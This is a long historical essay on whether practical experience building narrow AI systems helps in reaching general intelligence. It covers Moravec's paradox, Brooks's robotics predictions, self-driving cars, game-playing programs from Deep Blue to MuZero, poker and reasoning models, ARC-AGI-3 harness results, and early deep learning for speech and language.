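In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Erdil (2024) contrasts two tasks in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s.

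Moravec's evolutionary account, that perception and movement are ancient and largely unconscious skills, also explains why their difficulty surprises people. People can't observe how they recognise a cup, so they assume that little is involved. They notice every step of multiplication, because the skill is new and clumsy, and conclude that it is hard. Designers who rely on introspection will therefore underestimate the skills that took evolution longest to build.

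*Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that carried a television camera and was steered remotely by a mainframe computer. The Cart crossed cluttered rooms one metre at a time, and the computer ran for about fifteen minutes before each move. Twenty metres took five hours, which was as long as the batteries lasted. Vision methods from earlier projects, which dealt with bright blocks on dark tables, were useless in natural scenes. Several other promising methods failed because they were too unreliable on the large number and variety of pictures from the Cart's camera.

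Some surprises had nothing to do with vision. Moravec's next robot, Pluto, had three wheel assemblies that could each steer and drive independently, so that it could move in any direction while turning. Coordinating them turned out to be an unsolved problem in control theory, and Pluto was soon "nearly immobile". His group built a simpler robot to continue the vision research. They also tried to define a programming language for roving robots and found that the languages for factory arms were unsuitable, because those were designed for a fixed sequence of actions and a rover keeps running into unexpected situations. They discovered this without building anything, although they might not have known to look for it without their years of work on the Cart.

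### Brooks and his predictions

Brooks drew a more radical conclusion in the 1980s and decided to build robots that only sensed and acted, without the reasoning that most of his colleagues regarded as intelligence. He planned to add more complicated behaviour later, to machines that already worked in the real world. In 1991 he gave two conditions for such machines. A robot is *situated* if the world around it directly influences its behaviour, without an abstract description in between. It is *embodied* if it has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. A talking robot face that responds well to people is situated but barely embodied, since it does not push against anything.

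This approach has worked for robots. Brooks reports that one company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The approach has done less well as a route to general intelligence, since the broadest systems so far learned mainly from text and have no bodies.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. The table draws on his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and on a later review from the summer, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

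| Prediction | Date he gave in 2018 | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Already safe to count as right |
| A driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers something that looks like it, with human help |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration yet |
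| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | In use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |

Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, too optimistic. He compares them with twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of those should have come true by the end of 2025, and by his count none had.

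His score slightly overstates his accuracy. He mostly predicted that something would not happen before a certain year, so he is right whenever progress is slow. He also grades his own predictions, and the grades can depend heavily on interpretation. For example, a passenger in San Francisco could reasonably say that his Waymo prediction was eight years out. His success with language models is also doubtful, because they are deep learning on a larger scale and he admits he had no idea that they would be the next big thing. His experience seems to have helped him most on questions about robots.

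### Self-driving cars and the march of nines

Self-driving cars show most clearly how a difficulty can stay hidden until people use a system. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was already driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, took Karpathy on a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close.

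Karpathy now calls what followed a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has its first nine, and is good enough for a demonstration. The second nine brings it to 99 per cent and the third to 99.9. In his experience, "every single nine is the same amount of work." If a product needs five nines, a team with an impressive demonstration has done about a fifth of the work. This is a rule of thumb, and he was unsure whether his own team had gained two nines or three in five years.

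The later nines matter partly because errors accumulate over a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

The Stanford Cart was a real example of this. Its journeys typically took twenty moves, and Moravec notes that every move had to be accurate for the journey to succeed. If each move had been accurate 90 per cent of the time, the Cart would have failed about seven journeys in eight, even though a programmer watching a single move would have thought the robot nearly finished.

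The formula is too pessimistic for a system that can detect a mistake and recover from it. A driver who misses a turning takes the next one. But a car cannot recover from hitting a pedestrian, so for some errors the required reliability is extreme. Patel cited a figure of one human mistake every 400,000 miles. Matching that would require between five and six nines of reliability per mile.

Other problems appeared only when there were many cars. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that this was safe. The company had introduced these requests early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. Brooks describes junctions full of Waymos waiting for answers. The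 company had to suspend its service.

Testing a single car would not have revealed this problem, but an engineer who knew about the confirmation requests could have calculated in advance how many workers a citywide power cut would require. The problem came from running a fleet, and people learned little about intelligence from it.

Brooks's encounter outside his house is more relevant to AGI. A lorry was unloading a long pallet on his steep street, and a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, although the load was sticking out and could have hit the delivery driver. Brooks stood in its way each time. He writes that any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. The car eventually did, and he thinks a remote worker had told it to.

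### Driverless services and robots in 2026

Waymo ran services in five US metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks expected Waymo to succeed, but reported that it pulled back from freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Amazon's Zoox served small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's taxis still had an employee on board or in a car following them.

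Driverless cars still need help from people. Remote staff tell Waymo's cars, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. The companies do not say how often their cars need help. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. This is compatible with Brooks's complaint, because a car that stops and asks for help may be very safe even if it cannot do everything a driver does.

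General-purpose robots are much further behind. Brooks says the humanoid robots that dance and somersault in videos have practised those routines for the exact floor and walls shown. He knew of none that could navigate a cluttered home that has even one step. Suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, but robot hands with fingers have improved very slowly, and machine learning has not sped this up. He blames the training methods, which he thinks ignore forces and inertia, as if the robot were a character in a video game.

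Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. But some makers of humanoids have been almost as cautious. Brooks quotes the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, who told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that the company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

### Difficulties of the task and of the method

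So far the evidence favours people who build things. However, some of the difficulties they found came from their methods and disappeared when the methods changed.

The 1966 memo shows how the old method in vision worked. The programmers decided which properties of a picture mattered, such as the ratio between two colours or whether a boundary was smooth and convex. They described a cylinder as one smooth convex face and another face with four edges, two straight and two curved, and the program looked for regions that matched this description. Later researchers designed much better features, but people still chose what the program should look for. One popular kind of feature was a count of the edges running in each direction in each small patch of the picture.

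In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in a competition to sort photographs into a thousand categories. It learned its own features from the raw pixels of about 1.2 million labelled pictures. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the best rival. Within a few years learned features had replaced hand-designed ones in most of computer vision.

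Narayanan points out that the main ideas of deep learning were available in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. In his account, researchers still needed graphics processors, which made it practical to train large networks. Much of what two generations of researchers had learned about designing features then lost its value.

This is a serious problem for the experience argument, which depends on the assumption that a design will fail if its designers ignore the difficulties that earlier builders discovered. AlexNet's designers ignored many of the difficulties that feature designers had run into, and they won. But one of them, Hinton, had worked on neural networks for decades, and the network's layers reused a much older idea, that a program should recognise a shape wherever it appears in the picture. So the case counts against experience with one method, and somewhat in favour of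 experience with training networks.

A researcher in 1984 might have told the two kinds of difficulty apart by checking whether a difficulty could be described without mentioning the method. Any system that sees has to cope with the same cup looking different from every angle, but only a program that looks for outlines has trouble when a shadow breaks an outline and makes one region look like two. The trouble with Pluto's wheels also came from the method, because a robot with simpler wheels did not have it. The surprises that a rover meets come from the world, so they can be described without mentioning a method.

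The check does not show how hard a difficulty will be for an untried method. The changing appearance of cups was a real feature of the task, but learning from a million pictures dealt with much of it. Asking whether the same method gave better results with more computing power would have helped more. Moravec came close to asking this. He argued in the 1970s that raw computing power was essential to intelligence, and in 1984 he calculated that a robot moving at a few kilometres an hour would need computers about a hundred times faster than his own. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, remarks in a list of questions for Moravec that hardly anyone believed him until the past few years. Moravec's years of waiting for the Cart may have helped him see the importance of computing power, but many of his colleagues had similar experience and did not see it.

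Nobody yet knows which kind of difficulty has held up self-driving cars. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the delay came from developing basic perception and common sense, which new systems now get with little extra work from large models trained on text and images. Karpathy was not sure how much these models really provide, and thought they still had many gaps. If Patel is right, part of the work in the march of nines was needed only because of the methods of the 2010s. Cars would still need several nines of reliability because crashes do so much harm, but each nine might take much less work.

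### Language models and the paradox

Narayanan argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A fair test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Many tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are easy for both, and many others, such as predicting share prices, seem to be hard for both. AI researchers find these dull or hopeless and rarely discuss them. The remaining tasks are hard either for people or for machines, but not for both, so anyone who looks only at those will find that what is easy for people is hard for machines.

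He is right that the paradox is not a law for ranking tasks. But the experience argument requires only that people badly underestimated how hard it would be to build some of the abilities an AGI must have, and the history of vision supports that.

Language models fit Moravec's paradox in one way, since AI systems now prove new theorems but no robot can yet be trusted to help an old person out of bed. They also weaken the paradox, because they learned conversation and a good deal of common sense from text, and both were supposed to be hard. Early language models wrote fluent prose but made mistakes in long multiplication, which is the reverse of what Moravec would have led people to expect. Narayanan adds that when Moravec called reasoning easy, he had in mind programs that planned how to stack blocks, which broke down outside small worlds with fixed rules.

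The supply of data and feedback may explain the pattern better than evolution does. Photographs and text are plentiful, and a computer can check a chess game or a formal proof without human help. Nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel when they grip and lift. If this explanation is right, robots lag because they lack data and feedback, and the lag could shrink quickly if someone found a good substitute. Narayanan therefore warns against taking comfort from slow progress in robotics. Someone who trusted Moravec's paradox in 2011 would have expected object recognition to stay hard for a long time, but AlexNet greatly improved it in 2012.

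## Games, from chess programs to reasoning models

If data and feedback explain which skills machines acquire first, games should come early, because a computer can play itself millions of times and score every result exactly. Programs did beat the best human players of chess, Go and poker before any robot could tidy a kitchen. But their builders learned very different amounts about general intelligence, as shown by two programs from the same IBM research centre in the 1990s, one for chess and one for backgammon.

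### Deep Blue and TD-Gammon

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. It chose its moves by tree search, in which a computer considers each of its legal moves, each possible reply, each answer to that reply, and so on, then scores the positions where it stops. The computer works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself.

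A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead produces 35⁶ final positions, or about 1.8 billion. A technique from the 1950s called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. If it always looks at the best moves first, it has to score only about 86,000 positions.

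The rest was largely a matter of speed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that when he designed Deep Blue's predecessor, he wanted to see what would happen if an existing type of chess machine ran about a thousand times faster. With ideal pruning, each half-move of depth multiplies the work by the square root of 35, or roughly six, so a thousandfold increase in speed lets the machine search about four half-moves deeper. Deep Blue's 480 custom chips examined some 200 million positions a second.

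Most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge was in how it scored positions. The designers tried to include every consideration they could find in chess books, plus remedies for every known weakness of computer players, and the chips recognised about 8,000 patterns. Grandmasters helped prepare the openings, and stored tables gave perfect play in endings with five pieces or fewer.

Hardly any of this was useful outside chess. The search method was general, but researchers had known it for decades. Even in chess, the hand-built scoring did not last. Stockfish, a leading free chess program, began scoring positions with a small neural network in 2020, and in 2023 its developers deleted the last of the hand-written scoring but kept the alpha-beta search.

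Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, got far less attention. It used a neural network to estimate each side's chance of winning, and learned by playing itself. After each move it adjusted its previous estimate towards the new one, which was usually a little more accurate because it was one step closer to the result. Sutton had worked out the theory of this method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. Tesauro's first version was given only the positions of the pieces, but it played about as well as the best earlier programs, which had relied on expert knowledge. Later versions, with some hand-designed inputs and a shallow search, came close to the best human players.

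Other researchers tried Tesauro's backgammon method on chess and Go and got disappointing results. Many decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore varied positions. They were wrong, but nobody showed this convincingly for about twenty years. Tesauro's narrow project had produced a general method, but experienced people in the field could not tell.

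### Racing fruit flies

The Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it breeds quickly in a bottle. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* (2010) quotes the complaint of John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, that competition and commerce had "taken precedence over using chess as a scientific domain". He compared this to geneticists organising fruit fly races and breeding winners. McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997), published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue won its match, describes the victory as both the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event.

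McCarthy did not object to narrow tasks, but he wanted researchers to use chess to find out how a player can choose a good move after considering very few positions. A team that only wants to win has no reason to study this if it can do so with faster chips. Two people with ten years' experience of chess programming may therefore know very different things, depending on their goals.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. After the match, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted his mistake and disputed the critics' claim that the result had no bearing on AI. He argued that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. But Deep Blue lacked breadth, since it could not even pick up a chess piece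 or talk about the game it had won.

Such a victory invites the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating an early success as a sign that the goal is near. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with the name. In 1958, for example, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They also expected that in the "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems that human minds do. The chess prediction came true almost thirty years late, with a machine that could only play chess.

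The fallacy is to misjudge how far there is left to go, so a first step may still be progress. Minsky had a reasonable case for taking first steps. A review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books includes Minsky's suggestion that people "might first need experience with working intelligent systems", built from makeshift parts if necessary, before they could design more economical ones. This is an early version of the experience argument. Deep Blue is a poor example of it, because the more economical chess program came twenty years later from people who had been working on learning.

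### What DeepMind took out

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, said from the start that its aim was general intelligence, and then spent years on games. Its founders wanted to test methods meant for much more than games on tasks that were easy to simulate and score.

The Atari system that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015 received the pixels on the screen, the score, and the list of possible joystick actions. (The programmer John Carmack later returned to the same games for his own AGI research.) A neural network estimated a quantity Q(s, a), the future score to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing well afterwards. After each action the program adjusted this estimate towards

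r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available next. The factor γ, set to 0.99, makes later points count slightly less than immediate ones. As in TD-Gammon, a later estimate corrects an earlier one.

DeepMind used the same network architecture, learning rule and settings for all 49 games, but trained a new network from scratch on each game, with the equivalent of about 38 days of play. Each network could play only the game it was trained on, so one that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. The system scored at least three quarters as much as a professional games tester on 29 games. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points.

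So only the method was general, and the team had developed it by practising on particular games. They chose the settings through informal trials on five of the 49 games. They also had to keep the learning stable, partly by storing past play and training on random samples of it, an idea from research on robot learning in the early 1990s. This is a clear example of experience with methods carrying over from narrow work.

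In Go, DeepMind went further and removed domain knowledge one piece at a time.

| System | What the designers removed | What they still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Most hand-written judgement of positions | Human games, the rules, some inputs specific to Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and most of the special inputs | The rules and the symmetry of the board |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The use of symmetry, and other features specific to Go | The rules of each game |
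| MuZero (2019) | The rules, as a simulator for planning ahead | The legal moves at each turn, and the results |

One of AlphaGo's neural networks learned to suggest moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. A second network estimated who was winning, and a tree search used both networks to concentrate on promising sequences of moves. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero began with random play against itself, and after three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee.

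AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost six, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Playing well with so much less search is much closer to what McCarthy had hoped for. In a *Science* article about AlphaZero, Kasparov argued that chess still had a role as a laboratory of cognition.

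MuZero planned without being given the rules. It learned to predict the rewards, the likely good moves and the eventual result for any sequence of moves it was considering. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games, so one method now covered both lines of DeepMind's work. It still needed separate training for every game, an exact score, and far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime.

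Each removal made the method more widely applicable without making it weaker, so very little of the domain knowledge had been necessary. But the people who removed it were experienced in computer Go. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, had written his doctoral thesis on learning and search in computer Go, with Sutton as one of his supervisors. His colleague Aja Huang had written a prize-winning Go program. Their careers do not prove that a newcomer would have failed, but DeepMind evidently thought specialists in a narrow field were worth hiring for a general project.

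### Poker and the value of thinking longer

As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, Noam Brown helped build a poker program called Claudico, which lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015. Claudico had computed nearly all of its strategy in advance and usually acted almost at once. Brown noticed that the professionals sometimes spent minutes on a difficult decision. He had spent the first years of his doctorate enlarging precomputed strategies about a hundredfold, and he began to wonder whether he was working on the wrong thing.

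Searching ahead is harder in poker than in chess because the players cannot see each other's cards. A chess position is equally good however the players reached it. In poker, the value of betting with a strong hand depends on how often the player would bet with a weak one, since opponents will fold against someone who never bluffs. A program therefore has to plan for other hands it could hold as well as the one it has.

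Libratus, which Brown built next with his adviser Tuomas Sandholm, dealt with this in several steps.

1. Before the match, it grouped similar hands and similar bets together to make the game smaller, then played itself at this simplified game. It gradually shifted towards the choices it would have done better to make. The result was a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint.
2. When a real hand reached the later rounds of betting, it used the blueprint to estimate how likely each player was to hold each possible pair of cards.
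3. It then built a much more detailed model of the rest of the hand and worked out a new strategy for every pair of cards it might hold. The calculation included a safeguard, so that an opponent could not gain by steering play into this part of the game.
4. If the opponent bet an amount that was not in the model, Libratus added that amount and calculated again.

In January 2017 Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This is an extrapolation, because nobody could have built the larger model. But Pluribus, a six-player program that he and Sandholm published in 2019, shows how much search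 reduced the cost of building a strong poker program. It beat top professionals with a blueprint that took eight days to compute on a single server and cost about $150 in rented computing.

Go had the same pattern. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, but its network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves without search. By the Elo formula, which predicts results from differences in rating, the full program should lose to the network alone about once in 200,000 games.

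Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 and said he would try to make these methods truly general. In September 2024 the company released o1, which Brown had helped develop. It was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It solved 74 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12 per cent. In his talks, Brown describes this as applying to language what he learned from poker.

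As far as OpenAI has disclosed, o1 does not use the poker algorithm's methods of estimating hidden cards and solving part of a game. Poker gave Brown reason to think that extra computation when making a decision could help as much as an enormous amount of extra training, and so to keep working on it. Reasoning models also have other origins. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) traces o1 to chain-of-thought research, in which people improved a language model's answers by having it write out intermediate steps.

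Poker is still among the best evidence for the experience argument. By building a system and watching it lose, Brown learned a lesson that later mattered for much broader systems. However, he could then explain it in a ten-minute talk, so although somebody had to do the work first, researchers who heard the talk did not have to repeat it.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and a reply

Sutton concludes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". He argues that available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding human knowledge of the domain is one of the few ways to get better results before the project ends. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and the two methods he identifies as able to use more of it, search and learning, overtake the rest.

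In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton counts Deep Blue as a victory for computation because it beat programs whose designers had tried to imitate human understanding of chess. This is fair, but Deep Blue also contained thousands of hand-chosen patterns, so it relied heavily on domain knowledge compared with AlphaZero, which appeared twenty years later. A program that supports the bitter lesson when it is built can become a counterexample once later programs need less domain knowledge.

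Sutton drew this lesson against domain knowledge from experience with methods. All four of his examples are narrow fields, and in each one people had to try both approaches before they could see which worked better.

The advice to use more computation helps only people who know which methods can make use of it. Go players have about 250 legal moves per turn, so even with ideal pruning, a machine a thousand times faster can search only two or three half-moves further ahead. For decades, nobody could write a good scoring function for Go either. Faster chips would not have turned Deep Blue's approach into a champion Go player. Researchers had to find a method that improved with more computation, much as language model researchers later had to measure their scaling laws.

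Brooks (2019) replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the celebrated learning systems still contained a lot of human design. Networks for labelling pictures, for example, were built to assume that an object is the same wherever it appears in the frame, and learning this from scratch would have taken far more computation. In his view, people had moved their ingenuity from designing features to designing networks. He also objected that such systems need vastly more examples than a person does, that only rich companies could afford to train them, and that the growth of computing power was slowing.

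The example of pictures has become less convincing. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a network with much less built-in knowledge of images did somewhat worse than the older kind when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on hundreds of millions. Sutton would have predicted this. Companies also kept increasing the computation they used by spending more money, even as chips improved more slowly.

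Brooks was right that somebody still has to design the network, choose its data and get the training to work. Sutton can accept this, because he argued against relying on knowledge of chess or vision, and the skills Brooks describes are mostly knowledge of how learning systems behave. If anything, Brooks's reply strengthens the case for experience with learning methods.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

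Deep Blue's builders knew years in advance which game it would play. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives a general model games it has never seen, without instructions. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses an action and sees what happens. It has to work out the rules and even the goal. At least two of ten members of the public solved each game completely the first time they saw it.

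The score depends on how few actions the model needs. If a person with a good but not exceptional result finished a level in *h* actions and the model took *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. The best model at the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

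Results since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

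| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in July with the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared 7.8 with 99.9 per cent.

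With the Provider Adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. It invented a shorthand in its notes for the objects, rules and plans in each game. When researchers gave it a place to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game, such as a maze solver and a program that predicted where guards would move. Deep Blue's team had spent years supplying this sort of domain knowledge by hand.

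People can still raise a model's score by supplying expertise themselves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens in the game. They report 99 per cent on the public games, a figure that ARC Prize has not verified. The foundation keeps such results off its official leaderboard because they may reflect the designers' intelligence more than the model's. Its early tests supported this concern, as one hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at zero on another.

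The low scores at the launch may also have exaggerated how badly models reasoned. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of these, although it had scored only 0.40 per cent on the official test. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in seeing shapes and positions. The comparison is rough, since the text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly and the official test used harder games than the five public ones. The foundation doubts that perception was the obstacle, because the right harness let a model solve some of the original games from the same grids.

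ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems people face. A developer could also train a model on millions of similar artificial puzzles. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. To make this harder, it designed the private games to differ from the public ones.

The gap between the two harnesses came from a problem that OpenAI's engineers had found in July by reading records of GPT-5.6 Sol's play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead,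 the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The engineers had to know how the model had learned to work to fix this, but they needed no knowledge of the games.

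## Speech, translation and the language models that followed

The models that can now work out how to play unfamiliar games grew from research on ordinary language tasks, such as transcribing speech, translating, and judging whether a review is favourable. The researchers mostly wanted systems that did those tasks better. Much of what they knew about the tasks did not matter later, but some of what they learned about training models did.

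### Deep Speech 2

In 2015 a typical speech recogniser was a chain of separate parts. One extracted features from the sound, another matched them to the sounds of the language, and others stored pronunciations or estimated which word sequences were likely. Specialists had spent decades tuning these parts and had to repeat much of the work for each new language. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes how Baidu, the Chinese search company, replaced most of the chain with one neural network.

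The network receives a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, and outputs letters. A transcript does not show which letter belongs to which moment. The training method therefore adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the correct transcript with the recording, and adjusts the network to increase the total. For Mandarin, the team switched the output to Chinese characters and changed little else. On three of four tests of people reading English aloud, the system made fewer errors than paid human transcribers. On recordings from buses, cafés and streets, it got nearly twice as many words wrong as the transcribers did.

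The team also trained the network on random samples of the English data to see how much the quantity mattered.

| Hours of speech | Words wrong, ordinary recordings | Words wrong, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei and colleagues sum this up as a 40 per cent cut in errors for every tenfold increase in data. That fits the second step well, but the first step cut errors by more than half. The error rate also fell with larger networks, from 10.6 per cent with 18 million parameters (the values that training adjusts) to 7.8 per cent with 100 million.

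Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, confirmed on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he had studied physics and computational neuroscience. His first experience of AI was at Baidu. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he had just tried adding layers, training for longer or using more data, and kept seeing very consistent patterns. He didn't know that this was an unusual way to think, and he called it "almost like beginner's luck". At first he assumed the patterns held only for speech. Over the next few years he also saw them in the video game Dota and in robotics, which many people regarded as a counterexample because robot data were scarce.

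Amodei found the pattern by building a narrow system, which fits the experience argument. But he needed only a short time working on one, and most career speech researchers did not draw the same conclusion. He thinks they were absorbed in their immediate problem. He also credits his assignment, since Baidu gave the group plenty of data and processors and asked for the best recogniser it could build, whereas a young academic has to come up with something clever and new. His simple experiments also depended on difficult engineering. The group wrote its own software for sharing work among processors, which helped cut a training run from several weeks to a few days.

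Two other members of the Baidu team, Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos, also looked beyond speech. They later co-wrote *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), which reported similar curves for translation, language modelling and images. Later studies, such as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), still cite it.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI tried an indirect way of judging whether reviews were favourable. Researchers usually trained a network on reviews that people had already labelled as favourable or unfavourable. They instead trained theirs on 82 million unlabelled Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, which is usually one character. The network kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 units, each holding one number. Training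 took about a month on four graphics processors.

The team then fitted a simple classifier to those 4,096 numbers, using labelled sentences from film reviews. It reached 91.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.2 for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. They found that the classifier relied almost entirely on one of the network's units. That unit alone sorted another standard set of film reviews with 92.3 per cent accuracy, and using all 4,096 raised this only to 92.9. When they held the unit at a positive value, the network wrote favourable reviews.

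Nobody had trained the network to represent sentiment. It presumably learned to because annoyed and happy customers choose different words, so tracking the reviewer's mood makes the next character easier to predict. Later language models rely on the same effect. To predict text well, a network has to learn about the things the text depends on.

This network had learned little beyond shopping. It did slightly worse on Yelp's business reviews than a simple classifier based on common words and phrases, and it did badly at judging how closely two descriptions of a picture were related. The team had chosen Amazon reviews because they resembled the reviews in the test, so the results did not show whether the method would work more broadly.

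### The Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, as a better way to translate. Most earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, so a computer could not process all the words at once, and information about an early word had to be carried through many steps to affect a late one. The Transformer connects every word directly to every other.

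For each word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by every word's key to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. If the matrices Q, K and V hold these lists for all the words, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√*d*) V

Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights.

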